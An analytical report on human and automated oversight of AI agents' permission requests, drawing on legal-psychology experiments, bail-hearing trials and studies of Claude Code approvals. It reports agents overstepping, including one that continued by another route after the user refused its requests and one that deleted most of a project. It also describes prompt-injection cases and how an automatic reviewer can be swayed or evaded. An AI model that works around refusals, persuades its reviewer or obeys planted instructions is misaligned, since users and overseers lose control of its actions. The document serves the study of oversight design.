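An opponent can be effective and still cost more than it saves. Its benefit comes from the bad requests that the approver would otherwise have allowed. If a share *b* of requests is bad, the average saving per request is *b* times the gain in the catch rate, times the harm that each extra catch avoids. Against this stand the opponent's own cost and the acceptable requests that the approver now wrongly refuses. An opponent therefore pays when

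*b* × gain in catch rate × harm avoided > opponent's cost + (1 − *b*) × rise in wrongful refusals × cost of each

Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, so *b* = 0.1%. An opponent costs $0.10 per request and raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points, for example from 30% to 80%. It also raises the wrongful refusal rate by one percentage point, and each wrongful refusal wastes $20 of someone's time. The right-hand side is then $0.10 + 0.999 × 0.01 × $20, or about $0.30 per request. The left-hand side is $5 if a bad request does $10,000 of harm, and half a cent if it does $10 of harm.

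| Per 10,000 requests | Harm of $10,000 each | Harm of $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bad requests caught | 5 | 5 |
| Harm avoided | $50,000 | $50 |
| Cost of the opponent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of about 100 extra wrongful refusals | $1,998 | $1,998 |
| Net result | $47,002 gained | $2,948 lost |

The opponent breaks even at a harm of about $600. Two-thirds of its cost comes from wrongful refusals, so a more accurate model would help more than a cheaper one. Even a free opponent with the same error rate would break even only at a harm of about $400. Delay can matter more than either the model's price or its errors. If each objection takes 30 seconds of a user's time at $60 an hour, the delay adds $0.50 per request and raises the break-even harm to about $1,600.

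The 50-point gain is optimistic for an opponent who sees only the request, because that opponent can catch only problems visible in the request itself. If one bad request in ten has a visible problem, the gain is at most ten points, and the break-even harm, excluding the delay, is at least $3,000. Cheaper remedies also reduce the gain an opponent can add. If a more informative prompt alone achieved 30 of the 50 points, the opponent would add only 20, and the harm would have to be about $1,500 to justify the same costs.

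The harm in the formula is an average over bad requests, and a few disasters can account for most of it. If one bad request in a thousand destroys $5 million of data and the rest do $10 of harm each, the average is about $5,010. An organisation that based its estimate on last month's incidents would probably miss the disaster and conclude that it didn't need an opponent.

The harm also has to include what other people lose. If a mistaken deletion costs the user $100 and a colleague $2,000, a user who counts only the $100 will switch the opponent off, even though their employer would want it on.

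## Experiments with people: hearing one side or both

The economists' models mostly assume an approver who correctly accounts for what the requester leaves out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this when they know they have heard only one side.

### Knowing that the other side is missing

In the first experiment, 137 students at San Jose State University read about six legal disputes. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor of a drugstore, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and the representative sued for false arrest. Some students acted as jurors, who read both sides' arguments and voted. The rest read a neutral summary, usually followed by one side's arguments, and guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

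The researchers made it easy for the students to allow for the missing side. They reminded the students at every case that the jurors had read more. The arguments added no facts to the summary and were predictable. For example, anyone who read that the union contract let the store keep representatives off the shop floor could guess what the store's lawyer would say.

The students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average they guessed 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. This range was 10.4 votes wide on average for students who had read one side and 11.1 for the jurors, who made the same guess about their fellow jurors. The one-sided readers were therefore slightly more confident than the jurors, but those who had read the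 plaintiff's side guessed less accurately, and those who had read the defendant's side were no more accurate.

Longer, spoken arguments had a larger effect. For two of the cases, another 203 students watched actors play the lawyers, who each spoke for nearly four minutes. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer guessed 12.6 votes, those who heard only the defendant's guessed 7.7, and those who heard both guessed 9.9. In the first experiment, the bias was strongest when both sides had good arguments and weakest when the jurors nearly all agreed.

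One question removed more than half of the bias in an experiment with 149 Stanford students. Before guessing, half of them had to say whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the guesses of students who had read opposite sides was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. The students expected the missing side's arguments to be almost as strong, so the bias came more from forgetting to consider them than from underrating them.

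A permission prompt could ask the user a similar question, such as how strong the case for refusing is, without needing a counter-party. But the Stanford students answered theirs for only two cases, and a user who sees the question two hundred times a day will probably click through it. The first experiment also gives some reason to worry about repetition, since the one-sided readers grew more confident over the six cases while the jurors grew less confident.

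A bias like this changes a yes-or-no decision only when the request is near the approver's threshold. Hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer raised the guess by 2.7 votes out of 20, or about 13 percentage points, compared with hearing both. Suppose an agent's explanation raised a user's estimate of safety by the same amount, and the user approves any request that seems at least 90% likely to be safe. The user would then wrongly approve requests whose real chance of being safe is between about 77% and 90%.

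The arguments added no facts, so these experiments address errors of judgment, not errors in the file. A counter-party that found new information in the repository could have a larger effect than the second lawyer did here.

A poor opponent can also make oversight worse. In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), people heard both sides of a dispute, and a weak case for one side often raised their confidence in the other. If an opponent misses the real danger in a request and raises a weak objection instead, the user may be more willing to approve the request than if nobody had objected.

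### A decision-maker who already leans one way

An approver who has just allowed 200 safe requests will expect the next one to be safe too. *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) examines whether opposing presenters can counteract such an expectation. The researchers led some participants to expect guilt before showing them the evidence in an assault case. Either one neutral person presented all the evidence, or two opponents each presented the facts that favoured their side. The participants' expectations affected their judgments less when they heard two opponents.

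The comparison is useful because the experiment replaced the opponent with a neutral presenter instead of just removing the opponent. But the experiment soon drew criticism, including *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973). One limitation is that the participants could only listen, whereas in many European courts without American-style opposing lawyers, the judge studies the file and questions the witnesses. An automatic reviewer can also investigate a request before deciding, so the result doesn't show that an opponent would do better than such a reviewer.

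The same researchers then studied how people search for evidence, in Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. People playing lawyers searched for facts, and the experimenters controlled how many were favourable. Partisan lawyers whose early finds were mostly bad for their client searched harder than neutral ones. This fits the economists' argument for paying people to take sides. However, the extra searching made lopsided cases look more balanced than they were. If nearly all of an agent's requests are safe, an opponent that searches until it finds an objection could make many of them look doubtful, which would raise the wrongful refusal rate.

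The opponent may also not notice that it is exaggerating. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on American legal procedure, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret the evidence and what they believe about their own case.

### Public defenders at bail hearings

Real judges make fast, repeated decisions when they set bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the case is resolved, and whether they must first pay a sum of money. In Pittsburgh, prosecutors took no part, and the judge usually decided about an hour before the hearing, using the charge and a computerised risk assessment, without speaking to the person.

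Anwar, Bushway and Engberg (2022), in *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings*, studied what happened when a public defender joined this process. The defender spoke first to the arrested person and then to the judge, who was still reading the paperwork. The defender could mention, for example, that the person had a job or could stay somewhere away from the alleged victim.

The county already provided defenders during office hours. In 2019 it hired two more for evenings, nights and weekends, but they could cover only about half of those shifts. The researchers therefore helped design two work schedules that alternated every two weeks. Someone whose hearing fell between 4 and 8 on a Sunday morning had a lawyer under one schedule but not the other. The researchers compared 2,002 hearings in shifts with a defender and 2,089 in the same time slots without one. Hearings were not assigned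 at random, but the two groups had similar charges, criminal records and judges.

Judges released 49% of people without requiring cash bail when no defender was present and 60% when one was. (The second figure is 59.2% in the version published in *Science Advances* in 2023, according to Hartley (2023), in *Legal Representation at Initial Bail Hearings Linked to Lower Use of Cash Bail*.) The share of people in jail immediately after the hearing fell from about 45% to 40%. Detention fell only for people facing nonviolent charges.

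Two weeks later, the two groups were equally likely to be in jail. People who stayed in jail only because they could not pay, and whose risk assessment recommended release, usually got a second hearing within three days, with a defender present. The early lawyer mostly helped people get out sooner who would have been released after that hearing anyway. Defendants with an early lawyer spent 0.29 fewer days in jail on average. Anwar and colleagues think that most of this benefit went to about 15% of defendants, who would each have spent nearly two fewer days in jail.

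The experiment can't separate the value of an opponent from the value of better information. The defenders brought facts that the paperwork lacked, and a form with boxes for the person's job and address might have supplied some of them. The defenders also persuaded judges to follow the risk assessment more often. The assessment never recommends cash bail, but judges set cash bail in about half of cases. Some of the effect may therefore have come from defenders drawing judges' attention to advice they already had.

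### More thefts and fewer days in jail

The defenders' work may have led to more rearrests for theft. Over the next six months, police rearrested 5.5% of people in the defender group for felony theft, compared with 2% of the others. Almost three-quarters of these rearrests were for shoplifting, which Pennsylvania treats as a felony after two earlier theft convictions, whatever the value of the goods.

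For every 1,000 defendants, the lawyers prevented about 290 days in jail, but rearrests for felony theft rose by about 35. The exchange is worthwhile unless one such theft does more harm than 8.3 days of detention (0.29 ÷ 0.035). Anwar and colleagues cite a survey in which the typical respondent would accept only one day in jail to avoid being burgled, and burglary is a more serious crime than felony theft. By that measure, the benefit is much larger than the harm. But the benefit goes to the defendants, while the thefts harm shopkeepers who had no say. Similarly, if a user refuses an agent's request because it might harm a colleague, the user bears the delay for the colleague's benefit.

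The increase in theft is also uncertain. The overall rearrest rate rose by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and the researchers found the theft result after breaking the total down by type of crime. Extra time out of jail can't easily explain a near tripling, because few people gained more than about two days. The researchers suggest that a night in jail or a bail payment may deter people, or that an easy release may embolden them. They could follow defendants for only six months before the pandemic changed the county's procedures, and some earlier studies found that detention increases crime in the longer run.

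Missed court dates did not increase, but this is less reassuring than it appears, because the next hearing usually came at least two weeks later, when the two groups were equally likely to be in jail.

### Smaller effects in Texas

Two trials in Texas randomly assigned lawyers by day. *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,246 hearings in Hays County and 2,988 in Potter County. The lawyers spent about nine minutes with each person before the hearing.

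| | Pittsburgh | Hays County | Potter County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge required no cash bail | 49% → 60% | 34%, no clear change | 13% → 16.5% |
| Time in jail | In jail just after the hearing: 45% → 40% | No clear change | Released within three days: 53% → 58% |
| Rearrest | Felony theft: 2% → 5.5% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The first figure in each pair is for hearings without a lawyer.)

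Judges in both Texas counties set lower bail when a lawyer was present, but people got out of jail sooner only in Potter. In Hays, the share of people who had to obey conditions, such as staying away from a certain person or place, rose from 36% to 52%. The judges there may have imposed more restrictions in place of higher bail.

In Hays, a prosecutor also attended on the days when a defence lawyer did, and spoke first, according to *Counsel at First Appearance Evaluation* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2023). The Hays judges went from hearing no advocate to hearing two, while the Pittsburgh judges heard only the defence. This might explain why the defence lawyers achieved less in Hays, but the counties differed in too many other ways to be sure.

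A lawyer cost about $32 per defendant in Potter and saved the county about $391 in jail costs, while in Hays a lawyer cost about $82 and produced no measurable savings. The same kind of opponent can evidently pay for itself in one place and not in another, so a company would have to measure the benefit on its own agents' requests.

These trials resemble permission requests more closely than the student experiments do, because the judges were experienced and decided many similar cases quickly. But a bail judge chooses among several amounts and conditions, and the right answer is seldom known even afterwards. The trials show that having a lawyer changes decisions and, in some places, shortens detention. They can't show whether judges got better at distinguishing people they should release from those they should hold, which a catch rate and a wrongful refusal rate would measure.

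### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A judge knows that a public defender argues for release because that is the defender's job. Psychologists have studied whether people take this kind of assigned opposition less seriously than sincere disagreement. Their usual example is the devil's advocate, a title the Catholic Church used from 1587 to 1983 for the official who argued against candidates for sainthood.

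The researcher who led two of the best-known experiments describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, each participant sat with three others, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The others' messages were scripted. Participants nearly always favoured a low sum. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it, but the wording was the same.

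Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, which compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or did not know. None of the three matched the sincere dissenter in the number and quality of solutions participants then proposed. Assigning the role removed the dissenter's advantage even when participants knew that the advocate believed the argument. The researchers suggest that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because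 they can't hope to change that person's mind.

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to assign an opponent to every request, but they concern how people think about open-ended problems, and neither experiment included a bad proposal that participants should have refused. An objection to a permission request can also contain a fact that the user can check, such as that a branch holds the only copy of someone's work. That fact is true whether or not the opponent is sincere, and the bail lawyers changed decisions even though everyone knew they were arguing because it was their job.

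Charles Schwenk, who studied these techniques in business decisions, compared them with giving the group only an expert's recommendation. Summarizing that research in *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry Effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that groups perform better with a devil's advocate, or with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan, than with the recommendation alone. An agent's request resembles the expert's recommendation, because the user hears one proposal and no criticism. An assigned critic could therefore be worth having even if a sincere one would be better.

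Assigned and sincere dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options, to see whether they would keep putting money into a losing one. Groups did this less when their members had really disagreed at the start and they also had a devil's advocate. This is one of the few experiments here with repeated decisions, though the groups had time to discuss each one.

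A dissenter can help a group even without being right. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when no member had initially chosen that candidate, because the disagreement gave them a reason to share what they knew.

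A sincere critic has another advantage when decisions come quickly. They object only when they see a problem, so the objection itself is informative. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. If an assigned opponent objects to all 1,000, its objections alone don't help the user identify the bad ones, and the user has to read every argument. If the opponent may stay silent, and objects to 25 of the bad requests and 50 of the acceptable ones, a third of its objections are justified. The user can then quickly approve the other 925 requests, five of which are bad, and spend the time saved on the 75 in dispute.

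## How people decide AI agents' permission requests

Users of coding agents today usually see no objections to the agent's requests, so their decisions show what people do when they hear only from the agent.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97%, which means the refusal rate had fallen by more than half. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become more careless, newer models may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may cover different kinds of prompt.

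Many users have also turned off some of the prompts. Claude Code lets them write an allow-rule, which tells it to run a certain type of command without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote at least one that allows almost any action.

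Other users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan is in plain language, comes up once per task rather than every few seconds, and arrives when it is still easy to change direction.

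But the gap could also arise if users paid equal attention to both. A plan combines many decisions, and a user who dislikes any one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan had 16 steps and the user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would object to at least one step in about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from refusing a command. A user may reject a harmless plan because they want the agent to write the tests first, while refusing a command usually means that the user thinks it shouldn't run. Once the user has corrected the plan, the actions that follow are more likely to be acceptable, so the high rejection rate for plans may partly explain the low refusal rate for actions. People who ask for plans may also be more careful. An experiment could test these explanations by showing some users a dangerous step in a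 plan and others the same step in a single permission prompt, but none of the studies discussed here did so.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a command's arguments. For example, a user might rightly approve a plan to delete old branches, and the agent could then write a pattern that also matches a colleague's current branch. Approving plans helps catch a wrong goal, but someone still has to check what the commands will act on.

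Developers use plans as a form of oversight. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described drafting plans with agents to make sure that both had the same requirements in mind and to make later checks easier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a level of review between the plan and the single action, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This lets the user judge related actions in context, but it only suits changes that the user can still undo.

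*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer for the user. According to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the oversight strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. Asking users to approve plans rather than individual actions might likewise reduce the number of bad requests without helping users spot the rest.

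### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment to measure directly how often people catch them. The 1,053 testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
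| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Asking the testers as well as the reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on these as on the rest, so the commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people too.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the timing of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have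 been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study gives no wrongful refusal rate for the testers, so it can't show directly whether they were rubber stamps. As a rough comparison, ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. A tester who refuses 17% of dangerous commands is clearly responding to what the prompt contains, but one who refuses 5% is doing little better than someone who refuses 3% of requests at random.

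The catch rate across all sessions is probably lower than 13.6%, because many users never see the prompt. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, a 13.6% catch rate in sessions with prompts works out to about 10% overall. Broad allow-rules would reduce the overall rate further.

### The test environment and a user's own project

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Someone whose own work is at risk may read more carefully, and will also recognise things a stranger can't, such as the name of the company's live database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, although they didn't know the evaluation was about permission prompts.

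The 13.6% catch rate may therefore be too low for an experienced developer guarding an important system, and it is probably too high for subtle mistakes like the branch deletion. These differences are less likely to account for the gap between people and software. Even if users caught danger three times as often in their own projects, they would catch about 41% of it, less than half of what the reviewer caught in the test.

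Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

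These numbers come from Anthropic, which was promoting its automatic reviewer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote the next day that he fully accepted the case against constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier article, it conceded that switching to the automatic reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

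### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better with more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

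The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer decided 12 requests, half of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
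| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the third screen, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the fourth screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also quotes the user's restriction, but the user has to notice the conflict.

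Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may also have helped, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens could plausibly be anything from 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Rearranging gave no visible help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, since people approved 7 of 30 of those with either screen.

The tradeoff between the screens depends on how rare bad requests are. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad and the study's error rates still hold, users would approve about 17 bad requests with the first screen and about 7 with the fourth. But with the fourth they would also refuse about 137 acceptable requests instead of 81, and at 17 extra seconds each, the 1,000 decisions would take almost five hours longer. For each additional bad request caught, users would wrongly refuse about six more acceptable ones and spend about half an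 hour more reading.

Half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which probably made them suspicious of every request and inflated both their wrongful refusals and their catch rates. Even with the least informative screen, they refused 45% of bad requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The volunteers had only 12 requests to decide and nothing else to do, while the testers were in the middle of a programming task.

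### Rules written in advance

An alternative to better prompts is to let users write permission rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

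One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model didn't clear automatically. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
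| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. The rules themselves did little harm, because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

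The 67% is partly misleading, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and the people left to answer may have been more permissive. But this can't explain why the group blocked less in total, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. After adjustment, the group blocked about 20 points less than the group that approved each action. That difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with the model did not.

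In the second group, the model cleared only harmless actions, so 7 of the 10 requests that reached participants were overreaching, compared with 7 of 18 in the first group. Participants approved slightly more of the overreaching requests than the first group did, even though a shorter list with a higher share of bad requests should be easier to police. This suggests that people don't automatically become more suspicious when software passes a request on to them. It doesn't show that cutting hundreds of prompts to a few would fail, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody.

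Some approvals of overreaching actions weren't mistakes. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan had asked participants beforehand what they wanted the agent to do in various cases. In the group with rules, 56 of the later requests were for actions where the participant had answered "never" but ended up with an "ask" rule. Participants approved 24 of these requests. A reviewer could have reminded them of what they had said a few minutes earlier, without having to argue that reading private messages is wrong.

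### Practitioners' habits and damaged files

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, who see far more prompts than the people in Yan's study. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that when a deadline is three hours away, he reads nothing, tests the result and ships it.

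These are people's own accounts, and confidence is a poor guide to how well someone checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They often missed it while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. They readily noticed defects that made a test fail visibly. The programmers were checking finished code, not permission requests, but the results suggest that people look closely when they see a sign of a problem.

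Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user objected to. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusal. An agent may treat a refusal as applying to one command when the user meant to rule out the whole approach.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures in user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. The other 25 involved uninformative prompts, as did 6 of the 80. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

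Public reports are not a representative sample, because people who refuse a bad request have no damage to report. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved losses that the user could not fully recover. Attaching an opponent to the permission prompt would often not have helped in those 80 reports, because there was no prompt. The opponent would have had to examine the agent's actions whether or not the user was going to see them.

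### Three causes of bad approvals

A person may approve a bad request for at least three reasons. The person may face too many requests to give each one proper attention. They may lack a fact they need. Or they may have the time and the facts, but fail to think of the reason to refuse because nobody states it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

The closest thing to a stated objection in any of the studies was a warning from the software. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Participants noticed a risk 8.6% of the time when they had seen only a static security notice, 20% with a reminder that stayed on screen, and 25% with an alert that interrupted them.

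The interruption helped much more when participants could easily check whether something was wrong. In a task about cover letters, it raised the share who noticed a problem from 6% to 40%. In a task about planning a trip, where checking meant going through a detailed itinerary, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. Many participants who noticed nothing trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. An opponent could have the same effect if it raises an objection that the user can't check. The user may approve the request anyway and feel safer because the opponent is there.

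| Study | Too many requests | Too little information | No one stating the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planted commands | Compared early and late prompts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hossain and colleagues | Not tested | Compared four screens | Not tested |
| Yan | Compared ways to reduce prompts, on a small scale | Not tested | Not tested |
| Salerno and colleagues | Practitioners' own accounts | Practitioners' own accounts | Not asked |
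| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* | 80 reports of actions approved in advance | 31 reports of uninformative prompts | No such category |
| Li and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested separately | Warnings, but no argued case for refusal |

There is fairly good evidence that people need fewer and clearer permission requests. But none of these studies included someone arguing for refusal, so the idea that this would improve people's decisions is a guess from other settings, such as bail hearings.

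### How far better information goes

More information would probably not have helped most of Anthropic's testers, because 86% of them approved a command whose text already showed the danger. Users who don't read a one-line command won't read a 12-step log. Showing these users fewer prompts, or making dangerous ones stand out, is more promising.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did read what they were shown, and the better screen cut their approvals of bad requests by 31 percentage points. But they still approved 24% of the bad requests when every necessary fact was on the screen. These were errors of judgment, which an opponent could correct without finding any new facts. It would only have to add the sentence that the fourth screen leaves out, that sending this file breaks the user's own restriction. At most, this could remove the remaining 24 points, which is less than the better screen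 had already removed.

A clearer display can also mislead users. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that a new way of showing what an agent had done made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect this was partly because of a column of green ticks beside requirements that the system had wrongly marked as met. An error in a summary is more dangerous than a gap in a log, because the user has less reason to look further.

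A system can also show users what a command did instead of asking them to predict it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen and accepted them. This gives the user better information and fewer prompts. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the harm, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. But the method can't restore a branch the agent has deleted from a shared server or recall a file it has sent.

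For actions like those, the user needs to know the effect beforehand, and the request may not describe it. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before it runs the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches could steal all the data it can reach. A prompt that shows the full command, its purpose and the user's instructions would still look harmless. To find the danger, someone would have to read the downloaded program before it runs.

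## Automatic reviewers that decide in the user's place

People catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, its automatic reviewer blocked the same share however long the session lasted. Auto mode, in which this reviewer decides in the user's place, is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. OpenAI has a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex, and neither system has a counter-party.

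### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project directory, where the user can usually undo changes with Git. It also lets through actions that the user's allow-rules cover. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as a rule for every Python program, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would skip the review.

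Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer is a separate AI model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Anthropic limits this reasoning to flagged actions because it is slow and expensive.

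After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Removing the agent's side of the argument

Sweden and Queensland dealt with one-sided requests by adding a lawyer for the other side. Anthropic instead removed the requester's argument. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations for them. Anthropic was concerned that an agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. Claude Code also withholds the results of the agent's actions from the reviewer, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions there.

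The students in Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's experiments leaned towards the side whose arguments they had read, even though those arguments added no facts. A reviewer that never reads the agent's arguments can't be swayed by them.

Anthropic tried two other versions of the reviewer. One that also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions did worse on a set of 52 real overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. One that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either version, and with so few actions in the set, some of the difference may be chance.

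Removing the agent's words also removes useful facts. Suppose an agent asked to "clean up old branches" has checked every branch that its pattern matches and found that the team merged them all months ago. The reviewer reads the deletion command but not the list of branches or the agent's account of the check, so it can't distinguish this deletion from one that would destroy a colleague's work. If the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

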